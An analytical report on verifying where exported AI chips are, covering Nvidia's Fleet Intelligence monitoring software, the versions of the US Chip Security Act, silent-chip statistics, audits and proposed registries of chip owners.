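The system that companies are installing relies on keys. Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that the software used both attestation data and network delay, and estimated which country a GPU was in. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had not formally confirmed at that point that the software could determine physical location.

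The product became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's technical post from that month, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, describes a small program, or agent, that the customer installs on each server. The agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer views the results on a dashboard. The data include:

- an inventory of the machines and the versions of their drivers and firmware;
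- power use, temperature and memory errors;
- how busy each GPU is, and the condition of its links to other GPUs.

The agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that the software also cannot switch off a GPU. Jacobs thought the first version was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

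Integrity checks run daily or on demand, but the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It does not support attestation on Hopper, the oldest of the three generations it covers, which includes the H100 and H200. TechRound, also relaying Reuters, reported that Nvidia was looking at options for older chips. As of May, the 2,000 H100s in Johor could appear on the dashboard with their temperatures and workloads, but without a signed proof of identity. The limitation may lie in the service rather than the chip, since H100s answered a timed challenge in the earlier demonstration.

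The technical post doesn't explain how the service would locate a GPU. It describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If the customer supplies that location, it is only a claim, and a dishonest customer could enrol a server in Shanghai as one in Johor. Network timing could expose this, but the published description doesn't give the position of the landmarks or the size of the error. It also describes the signed evidence as measurements of the GPU's configuration and doesn't mention location among them.

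### The November 2026 requirement

Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, benefits Nvidia could withhold from providers that did not enrol. Participation otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

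*NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, released on 30 November, extended the requirement to neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. The announcement came a day before members of Congress were due to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes its description of Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customer sites after delivery.

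TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes the tool as letting Nvidia do the verifying, but according to Nvidia, the customer does it. A BIS audit is supposed to check the customer, so a report that the customer downloads from a dashboard is weaker evidence than a reply that BIS times itself.

Much about the requirement is still unclear. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) lists the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing as unknown. TechRadar found no enforcement procedures or penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits. Nvidia also did not name the companies affected. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export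 control programs* (Moran, 2026) suggests that they could include the Dutch company Nebius and Australia's IREN. The change may be small for IREN, since it tried the software before its release.

Honest suppliers have a reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the wider US rules were adding more compliance work for customers who had already passed screening, but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped them get approval for GPUs.

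Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nobody can calculate what share of the total this is, because Nvidia has not published the number of GPUs that fall under the requirement, as TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes. In its technical post, Nvidia says its own DGX Cloud service has "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, so 100,000 is about half of that fleet at most. Quiver Quantitative summarises a plan to install more than 250,000 in South Korea alone. The worldwide total must be larger than either figure, so the tool probably covers only a small part of it.

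The 100,000 GPUs are also unlikely to be representative. Most of their operators presumably enrolled while the tool was voluntary, and a company hiding GPUs would have had little reason to join. The figure also doesn't distinguish Hopper GPUs from the newer ones that can attest.

### Verified, contradicted and silent

A location check on a particular chip can have three results.

The chip is **verified** if it returns a valid signature quickly enough to rule out every restricted place.

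A declaration is **contradicted** if a chip at the declared site could not have produced the evidence. Suppose a GPU declared in Johor answers a landmark in Shanghai in 3 ms. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply must have come from within 450 km of Shanghai, so at least the GPU's key is not in Johor. A slow reply to a landmark in Singapore would not contradict the declaration.

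The chip is **silent** if no valid reply arrives. A reply that is too slow also counts as silence in practice, although it shows that something with the right key is switched on.

Contradictions are valuable but likely to be rare. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai, and that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed it had shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Because Blackwell supports attestation, a tracking agent could in principle also have revealed this contradiction, but only if the people running the servers had left it installed and connected. Anyone who smuggles a server can also block its connection to Nvidia. Most diverted chips would therefore be silent, unless their holders had extracted the keys, in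 which case the chips might even pass as verified.

### Why most silent chips may be innocent

Lawfully held chips may also fail to respond. A faulty GPU may spend weeks at a repair shop, and a spare may sit in a storeroom without power. Some operators keep their machines on networks with no connection to the internet, often for security reasons. Owners sell old GPUs for parts or scrap them without telling anyone. A firewall update can also accidentally cut off a whole data centre.

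Whether a silent chip deserves suspicion depends on how common these cases are compared with diversion. Let p be the share of all chips that smugglers have diverted, s the chance that a diverted chip is silent, and q the chance that a lawful one is. Then

share of silent chips that are diverted = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the one million GPUs in a fleet, and all 1,000 are silent. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of innocent silence.

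| Lawful GPUs silent at the time of the check | Innocent silent GPUs | All silent GPUs | Share of silent GPUs that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 5,995 | 17% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 20,980 | 5% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,950 | 2% |

If 2% of lawful GPUs failed to answer, about 20 of every 21 silent GPUs would be lawful. A silent GPU would have a 5% chance of having been diverted, compared with 0.1% for a GPU chosen at random from this fleet. That would narrow the search considerably, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

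Waiting helps with some of the innocent cases. If three-quarters of the silent lawful GPUs started responding again within a month, the share of lawful GPUs that are silent would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and about one in six of the remaining silent GPUs would be ones that had been diverted. But waiting would also give smugglers a month's head start. It doesn't help with scrapped GPUs or those on isolated networks, which stay silent however many times the landmark contacts them. For those, officials need a declaration from the operator and a way to check it, such as a visit to the isolated site or a recycler's receipt with serial numbers.

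The number of false leads also overstates the work, because inspectors visit buildings, not individual chips. Suppose the invented fleet is spread across 500 data centres with 2,000 GPUs each. If 2% of GPUs are silent on any day, an ordinary data centre would have about 40 silent GPUs. If all 2,000 went silent at once and stayed that way, officials would know where to look, and a single visit might establish why. A smuggler who took one server with eight GPUs would raise the count only from 40 to 48, as could an ordinary server fault. Silence is therefore much better evidence of a large diversion from one site than of small thefts from many.

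### A chip, a region and a time

Suppose the key cannot leave the chip, the landmark is honest and the reply takes 2 ms. If the signal travels at fibre speed, this shows only that the GPU with a particular identity was within 200 km of Singapore at 09:00 on 3 March. The operator could disconnect the GPU an hour later and put it on a truck, and the 09:00 result would still be correct.

The result does not show who owns or uses the GPU. If the Singapore company had sold the GPU overnight and left it in the rack, the next day's result would differ only in the date. The same would be true if the operator had given someone else access to the server, as in a hypothetical example from TradingCenter.

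Fleet Intelligence gathers more than this minimum. Its usage data could show that a GPU had been busy all night, but not who had used it. The customer account has a name on it, but Nvidia offers the service to GPU owners, data-centre operators and cloud tenants. In Johor, the account could be in the name of the Singapore company, the Malaysian operator or a tenant that rents the machines.

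## What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia decides which customers must run Fleet Intelligence and could drop the requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act would legally require the US Commerce Department to make safeguards against diversion a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its licence or the export rules do not allow.

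The bill has changed a good deal since 2025. The first version would have required exporters to report chips that had reached the wrong user, but the most recent public version would not. Both versions would allow but not require Commerce to verify who owns an exported chip.

### From two bills to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3447, also titled the *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the same stated purpose. Its co-sponsors included Bill Foster, a Democrat. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute, a new text that replaces the original. The vote was 42–0, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

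The sponsors then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century, so it often includes measures that might not get a vote of their own. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, 219 to 206. It is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list it among the bill's technology provisions.

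Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the senator's website, cited unnamed sources in mid-July who expected the Act to go into the Senate's defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the defence bill included the Act and two other chip bills by November. The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

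On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three bills in the final package. His was the last approval the sponsors needed. Inclusion was a hurdle because a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had led a lobbying effort that got a different chip bill removed from the defence package. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that the package could come out within days. Both chambers still had to pass it.

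The final wording was therefore not yet public on 4 December. It is also unclear from "minimal changes" which version the negotiators started from, and the versions differ on several points below.

### From "where is it?" to "is it in China?"

S. 1705 would give Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that every covered product have a location verification mechanism. Each product would need one before being exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or physical, but Commerce could require only techniques that were already feasible on the day the Act became law.

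The bill identifies the covered products by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes exporters use to determine which controls apply. The main ones are 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The bill also covers products under related numbers and any numbers that later replace these.

The committee's substitute changed the check so that the mechanism must show whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". It also gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author supports the bill and says they have no legal experience, quotes the substitute at length. Huizenga's June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that Commerce adds.

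Suppose someone moves the 2,000 H100s from Johor to a data centre in Jakarta without permission. A mechanism that met the 2025 requirement should detect that they had left their declared site. One that met the 2026 requirement would not have to detect the move unless Commerce had added Indonesia to the list. The two requirements would differ in the same way if the chips were moved across Johor to a different operator's building.

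The newer requirement suits the technology better. Signal delay can show that a chip in Johor is not in China, but it can't show whether the chip is in Johor or across the strait in Singapore, so a requirement to prove the exact site would have been hard to meet with that method alone. However, an exporter could comply fully with the newer requirement without ever establishing the site.

The June amendment also excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres. The H100, a data-centre GPU, is still covered.

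The requirement would probably not apply to chips already abroad, such as H100s that had been running in Johor for a year when the Act passed, because both texts attach it to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country. A later transfer could make it apply. But the export-control statute defines a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user, and the Singapore company could sell its title to another investor without changing either.

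### Four ways to comply

The June amendment lists the mechanisms that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the end-user's approved site;
- periodic statements by a company that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

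The list begins with "including" and joins its items with "or", so an exporter might comply without any signal from the chip, if Commerce allowed it. The March substitute has a similar list. According to Rehman, it offers about four options, and Commerce decides which to require. Eastland similarly describes the final Act as calling for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods.

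The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but no chip signs them. They are assurances from a business, and the conditions attached to them are strict. The business must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company, or be one that Commerce considers reliable. The US company or its subsidiaries must also certify that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, operate them, do or directly supervise any repairs, and handle their disposal. (The drafting doesn't make clear how these conditions apply to a reliable company that isn't American.)

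This clause contains more about the custodian than any other. A large US cloud company with its own building in Johor could probably meet the conditions. The Singapore company could not meet them through its Malaysian operator unless Commerce approved one of the two as reliable, and even then someone would have to show who controlled the machines from day to day. "Control" here means physical and operational control of the hardware, so the US company could meet every condition while renting all its computing to the developer with a parent in China.

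Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and parties. For example, it might accept company statements from a US cloud provider in Ireland but demand both pings and audits from a new reseller in Malaysia. It could waive requirements altogether only if the Secretary of Commerce found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

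### What exporters would have to report

S. 1705 would require anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered product to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that the product was somewhere other than the location in the licence application, that someone had diverted it to a user not named in the application, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes disabling or spoofing the location check.

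The duty to report depends on what the exporter learns. A server manufacturer that sold the H100s to the Singapore company and never asked about them again might have nothing to report, even if the chips were in Shanghai.

The phrase "a user other than the user specified" is also unclear when applied to Johor. If the application named the Singapore company as the end-user, the developer is certainly a different user. But the Singapore company has only leased out machines that it still owns, so a lawyer could argue that nobody has "diverted" anything. S. 1705 doesn't define "user" or "end-user", and BIS's definition of an end-user may fit neither company.

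Under the March substitute, the rule would instead require exporters to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a product had *not* gone to a destination of concern. Exporters would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, but would then have to report a chip that still didn't respond, even without evidence of wrongdoing. Evidence of tampering would remain reportable, while the separate duty to report a different user would be dropped.

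Most of the reports would probably concern lawful chips. In the previous section's hypothetical fleet of a million GPUs, where 2% of lawful GPUs failed to respond, BIS would receive nearly 21,000 reports, of which 1,000 would concern diverted GPUs. Allowing time for repairs would prevent many of the false reports, but BIS would still need a way to sort reports by site and size to avoid spending most of its effort on technical faults such as broken firewalls.

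The June amendment has nearly the same clause, but it calls for a final rule that "may include" a reporting requirement, where the March text says "includes". Under the June wording, Commerce could require mechanisms on every exported chip without ever requiring anyone to report a failure.

| | S. 1705 (May 2025) | Committee substitute (March 2026) | Huizenga's amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
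| What the check must show | The chip's location | Whether it has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any that verify location | Audits, pings and other options | Audits, company statements, pings, or others Commerce accepts |
| Deadline for the check | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Report a wrong place | Required, on credible information | Required if the check can't rule out a destination of concern | Up to Commerce |
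| Report a different user | Required, on credible information | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Report tampering | Required, on credible information | Required | Up to Commerce |
| Record of location and end-user | Up to Commerce | Up to Commerce | Up to Commerce |

### The power to verify ownership

A clause near the end of S. 1705 is more relevant to control than the location requirement is. It lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported covered products "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", keep a record of covered products with the location and current end-user of each, and require licence holders to supply the information for that record.

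The June amendment keeps the wording of the first two powers and expands the third. Commerce could demand information about a product on its way to a foreign country from almost every firm that handles it, including those that design, make, sell, ship, guard or oversee it, or transfer it under a licence. In the Johor example, that might include the distributor and the Malaysian operator as well as the original exporter. These companies are the most likely to know if the GPUs have changed hands. It is unclear how easily a US agency could compel a Malaysian operator to answer, although the operator would have a reason to cooperate if it wanted more chips.

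The power to verify ownership also applies to any covered product that someone "has exported". Commerce could therefore verify who owns H100s that reached Johor before the Act and have no tracking mechanism.

Commerce may verify ownership and keep a record, but both texts list only the location and current end-user as the record's contents, not the owner. Commerce could add the owner, and an official who had verified the owner would presumably note the name somewhere. Still, a record with only the listed items could give an address in Johor and the name of a user without mentioning the Singapore company.

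Neither text defines ownership either. Ordinarily it means legal title, which an invoice in the Singapore company's name would establish. A broader reading would include whoever ultimately owns the company. That would bring Commerce closer to identifying X, the unknown party behind it, but an ultimate owner isn't always the beneficial controller. Elsewhere the export rules call for a recipient's "ultimate parent", so Congress could have used that phrase in this clause but did not.

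The next table shows which of the five relations each clause reaches.

| Clause | Version | Relation it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | 2025 | Site |
| Check for destinations of concern | 2026 | Site, but only as "not in a listed country" |
| On-site audits | 2026 | Site, and usually custodian |
| Company statements of continuous control | June 2026 | Custodian |
| Report of a different user | 2025 | The end-user on the licence, who may not be the operational user |
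| Report of tampering | All | None directly |
| Power to verify ownership | 2025 and June 2026 | Legal owner; beneficial controller only on a broad reading |
| Record of location and current end-user | All | Site; operational user only if "end-user" includes renters |
| Study of workload verification | 2025 | What the chip computes, but not who decides it |

The last row refers to a study that S. 1705 would require within a year. Commerce and the Defense Department would look for additional mechanisms and would have to examine "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computation a chip is doing. Such a check might show that the 2,000 H100s were training a large model. It wouldn't identify the developer, but it would give officials a reason to ask for the rental contract. The June amendment drops workload verification from the list of methods to study, although Commerce could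 still examine it.

The final bill probably keeps the ownership power. The first text and the June 2026 text both included it, and Rehman reports that section 6(c) of the March substitute also allows a record of locations and end-users. Eastland describes the changes as minimal, which also suggests that the power remains. But her short description of the final Act mentions only the tracking or inventory requirement, so it doesn't confirm this.

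### What supporters say the Act would reveal

Most of the bill's supporters promise that it will stop smuggling, a more modest goal than finding out who controls the chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that they don't end up with the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to, according to Eastland. A release from another House committee, reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, presents the bill as a response to that committee's findings about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its use of advanced chips.

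Warren describes the bill well, since a location check is best at establishing which country a chip is in. Mast's goal goes beyond what the main requirement can achieve. A working check could expose H100s that the Chinese military had smuggled into China, but if the military were renting H100s in Johor through a private company, no location check would reveal it.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, makes the broadest claim. Its summary says the required mechanisms would detect and prevent smuggling to unauthorised countries "and end-users". The part about countries is a fair description of both versions. The part about end-users was arguable in 2025, when exporters would have had to report diversion to a different user, though that information would have come from people and documents, not from the mechanism on the chip. It is harder to defend for the 2026 texts,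 which require the mechanism to detect diversion only to particular countries, although an audit might still find an unexpected tenant.

None of these supporters claims that the Act would reveal the beneficial controller.

### Two other proposals from 2025

In early May 2025, before he joined Huizenga's bill, Foster was planning more drastic legislation that would have stopped chips from starting up without a valid export licence. Tracking can warn officials that a chip is in Shanghai, but only if the chip responds. If the chip wouldn't start, it would be useless to whoever smuggled it, and officials wouldn't have to find it. But the scheme would need some way to signal to the chip whether it was licensed, and anyone who could forge or block that signal would also have power over the chip.

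S. 1705 contained no such requirement. It did order a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have led to something similar. The June amendment omits that study and adds a clause about kill switches, discussed below.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to inform on smugglers. The Senate has passed it, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

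BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. A person whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines BIS collected, so the reward from a $20 million fine would be $2 million to $6 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days while the case was active. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for making lawful reports. Federal employees acting in the course of their duties and people on terrorism or sanctions lists could not claim a reward.

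This bill may have a better chance of reaching X than anything in the Chip Security Act, even though it involves no chip technology. An informant can connect a machine to a person directly, which a reply from a landmark server never does. An accountant at the Singapore company might know who pays for the GPUs and who instructs the directors, and a data-centre technician in Johor might know which servers left at night. But this evidence depends on somebody being willing to talk. It would also be patchy, and some of it would be wrong or malicious, since a reward attracts bad tips along with good ones.

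### Is the tracking feasible?

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds abroad and, days later, promoted it as a "new piece of technology" in a statement after a Senate hearing. Eastland presents the two positions together, and they are hard to reconcile if "infeasible" meant that no such system could work.

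The industry's objection is more reasonable if it was about tracking a chip whose owner is trying to hide it. Nobody has published a large test of that kind. The best public results come from cooperative hosts, and an owner with physical access may be able to extract a chip's key. A company that can locate its willing customers' GPUs could still honestly doubt that it can locate a smuggler's.

The bill addresses part of the objection. Commerce can require only feasible techniques, and the 2026 texts allow audits, which need no new technology. The June amendment goes further by first requiring a public assessment of the options, their costs and their reliability. A report to Congress is due after 210 days and proposed regulations after 270. The final requirement has to be consistent with the report's recommendations, so Commerce could leave out pings if it decided they were unreliable. The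 March substitute instead called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

The techniques must be feasible on the date of enactment, but Commerce's assessment continues for months afterwards. On a strict reading, Commerce could not rely on a method that first became practical during that assessment. The amendment addresses later progress through separate reviews of possible "enhancements", the first due after two years.

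Under another clause, the amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate location verification that requires physical changes to the hardware. This keeps costs down and lets manufacturers use existing designs, but it also limits how robust the early checks can be, because Commerce has no instruction to require better protection for the keys inside new chips. If a custodian can extract the key from an H100, a software update may not fix the problem.

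### New weaknesses and foreign trust

Another objection is that any feature that lets an outsider query a chip could also give an attacker access, and that foreign customers may not want to buy hardware that the US government can monitor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

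The episode is weak evidence about the technology, because an accusation doesn't show that a backdoor exists and China has its own reasons to favour domestic chips. It is better evidence about foreign buyers' trust. When the regulator acted, S. 1705 was before the Senate. The bill called for a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder what the study might recommend.

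In response, Huizenga's amendment lists things that the Act does not direct Commerce to do, including requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. (A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area.) Commerce would also have to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when considering enhancements, and explain how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws.

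This is a real concession, but it is weaker than a ban. The clause says that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch, which leaves open whether Commerce may choose to require one. Commerce would find it awkward to claim that the Act authorised kill switches after Congress had written that sentence, but it has other export-control powers, and the same list says that the Act doesn't limit them. The clause therefore gives customers in Malaysia or the Gulf no firm assurance that Commerce won't require kill switches.

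The design of the check matters more for security than this clause does. The June text would allow a check in which a landmark sends a random number and gets back a signature. The landmark receives very little information and can't change anything on the server. The text would also allow an agent that sends temperatures, workloads and firmware versions to a company's cloud service, which gives an attacker more to target.

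Supporters also argue that tracking could increase trust between the United States and its customers. S. 1705 says that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to more countries. Both S. 1705 and the June amendment would require Commerce to report on that possibility. An honest buyer in Johor may find waiting for a licence each month more of a nuisance than hourly location checks. But the texts only ask for recommendations, so the buyer would be accepting checks now in return for easier licensing that might never come.

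### Periodic audits and slow deadlines

Rehman argues that the bill is too lenient because the substitute accepts "periodic" audits, which could mean a scheduled visit every six months. Operators who know when inspectors are coming can hide violations beforehand. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits in addition to scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections.

Advance notice of an audit helps some cheaters more than others. If smugglers have permanently sold the Johor GPUs to a buyer in Shanghai, they can't easily bring them back for an audit. A scheduled audit that checks serial numbers on running machines should find them missing, though perhaps not for months. Notice is much more useful to someone who wants to make a site look compliant before the auditors arrive. The schemers in the Super Micro case needed time to fill racks with replicas, and an operator who rents machines to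 a forbidden customer needs only a day's warning to move the customer's work elsewhere.

The Act does not rule out surprise visits. Commerce could include them in its regulations, and since it may vary the requirements by region and party, it could reserve them for riskier sites. The objection is that the Act leaves this decision to Commerce. BIS also has few inspectors to send at short notice, and the regulations would not change that.

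Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the original bill's 180-day limit would expire in late June 2027, and the one-year limit at the end of December 2027. Any enhanced mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because the 2026 texts would give Commerce two years to finish its first assessment and up to two more to impose them. The 2025 version would have required them within three years and said that Commerce "shall" impose any it found appropriate, which the later texts changed to "may".

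Rehman suspects that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, pressed for the delay, but offers this only as an assumption. There is also an ordinary reason for a longer deadline, since Commerce has to consult the public and publish a draft rule before the final one. Rehman points out that the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

Rehman's last objection is that Commerce "may" keep a record of locations and end-users but doesn't have to. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and could later help verify an international treaty on AI. The case for this is strong, because a ping or an audit is easier to interpret if officials already know which chips they should find and who is supposed to have them. But a compulsory record would be only as accurate as the reports used to update it, and neither S.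 1705 nor the June amendment specifically requires an owner to tell Commerce about a resale.

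## Registries of chip owners and the problem of resale

A registry can show a chip's current owner only if someone reports each sale. The Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, so the fuller designs come from researchers and advocacy groups. In a complete design, the maker records each chip's serial number at manufacture, and the buyer and seller both confirm every later transfer. Auditors then compare the entries with the machines they find in data centres and with the number of chips the factories made.

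### What an entry contains

The chip's maker is its first registered owner. When a server builder buys the chip, the maker submits the serial number and the buyer's name, and the registry lists the builder as the new owner once the builder confirms the sale. Without this confirmation, a company that had sent GPUs to China could claim to have sold them to an innocent firm in Singapore. The safeguard fails if the buyer colludes with the seller.

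The registry could also require the buyer to obtain a signature from each chip, using the same random-number challenge as a location check. That would prove that the buyer can reach the chip, though not that the buyer owns it. To get these signatures, a distributor would have to unpack and power up every server it resold, so this step would probably have to wait until the chips arrived at a data centre.

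A useful entry might have these fields:

| Field | Who supplies it | How an auditor could test it | Owner's word only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number and public key | Maker | Signed reply from the chip | No |
| Model and TPP | Maker | Maker's specifications | No |
| Serial number of the server | Server builder | Inspection | No |
| Legal owner | Buyer and seller | Invoices and payments | No, but both parties may lie |
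| Owner's ultimate parent | Owner | Company records | Yes |
| Site and custodian | Owner | Timed challenge, inspection | Yes, until tested |
| Status: running, spare, in repair or scrapped | Owner | Signed reply, recycler's receipt | Yes, until tested |
| Long-term tenant | Owner | Rental contract | Yes |
| Date and result of the last check | Auditor | Second audit | No |

The chip's maker can vouch for what the chip is, but information about its owner, location and renters comes initially from people with a stake in what they report.

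Even the serial number is weak evidence if the auditor reads it from a sticker. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, a New York resident, with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, an undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. An auditor would get stronger evidence by reading the number from the running chip and having the chip sign it.

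### Checking the entries against factories and racks

Counting is easiest at the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on how governments could verify rules about AI training, cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size that efficient AI chips need. If inspectors know how many working chips these plants produce, the registry has to satisfy a simple balance:

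chips made = chips with registered owners + chips recorded as destroyed + chips missing.

If a plant makes 500,000 working GPUs in a year and the registry lists only 498,500, someone has to explain the other 1,500. Comparing these totals is a good way to find chips that were never registered, but it can't reveal chips registered to the wrong owner. If the Singapore company secretly sold 800 of its 2,000 GPUs in Johor, the totals would still match, because every GPU would still have exactly one registered owner.

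For those errors, auditors have to visit data centres and check a random sample. If a share f of the registered chips is missing from a site and the auditors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If half of the Johor GPUs were missing, a random sample of ten would include a missing one more than 99.9% of the time. If only one server with eight GPUs were missing (0.4% of the total), even a sample of 100 would include a missing one only about a third of the time, and the auditors would have to check more than 600 GPUs to be 95% sure of finding one. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting that a data centre has been emptied than that a server is sold now and then. It also tests only whether the chips are there, so the auditors still need sale documents to learn whether the owner has changed.

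### Who would keep the registry, and of which chips

Shavit wants a "chip directory" for checking what models companies train, rather than for export control. Governments would inspect a random sample of a company's chips and read the logs stored on them to learn whether the company had trained a forbidden model. This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of the company's chips, since otherwise the company could train the model on chips it had never declared.

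An international consortium of governments would run the directory, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites for its members. The directory would track the silicon from the factory through cutting and packaging, which happen at many more sites, to the final owner. If unfinished chips disappeared on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible, so each holder would have a strong reason to record passing them on. Owners would have to update the directory whenever they resold or lost a chip, and the same random inspections would check whether they had. Shavit would consider exempting individuals who buy a few data-centre chips, as long as their purchases stayed a small part of the total.

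Convergence Analysis, a research group, studied a more limited registry in 2024, which BIS would run for high-end AI chips. Registering chips at manufacture would be much easier than tracking later transfers, because it would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors. Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on defence exports, provide a precedent for making American organisations report transfers.

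However, the study found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that didn't report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as American surveillance. It also thought the president could order BIS to create the registry but would need Congress to fund it, and that BIS couldn't afford to enforce it without that funding.

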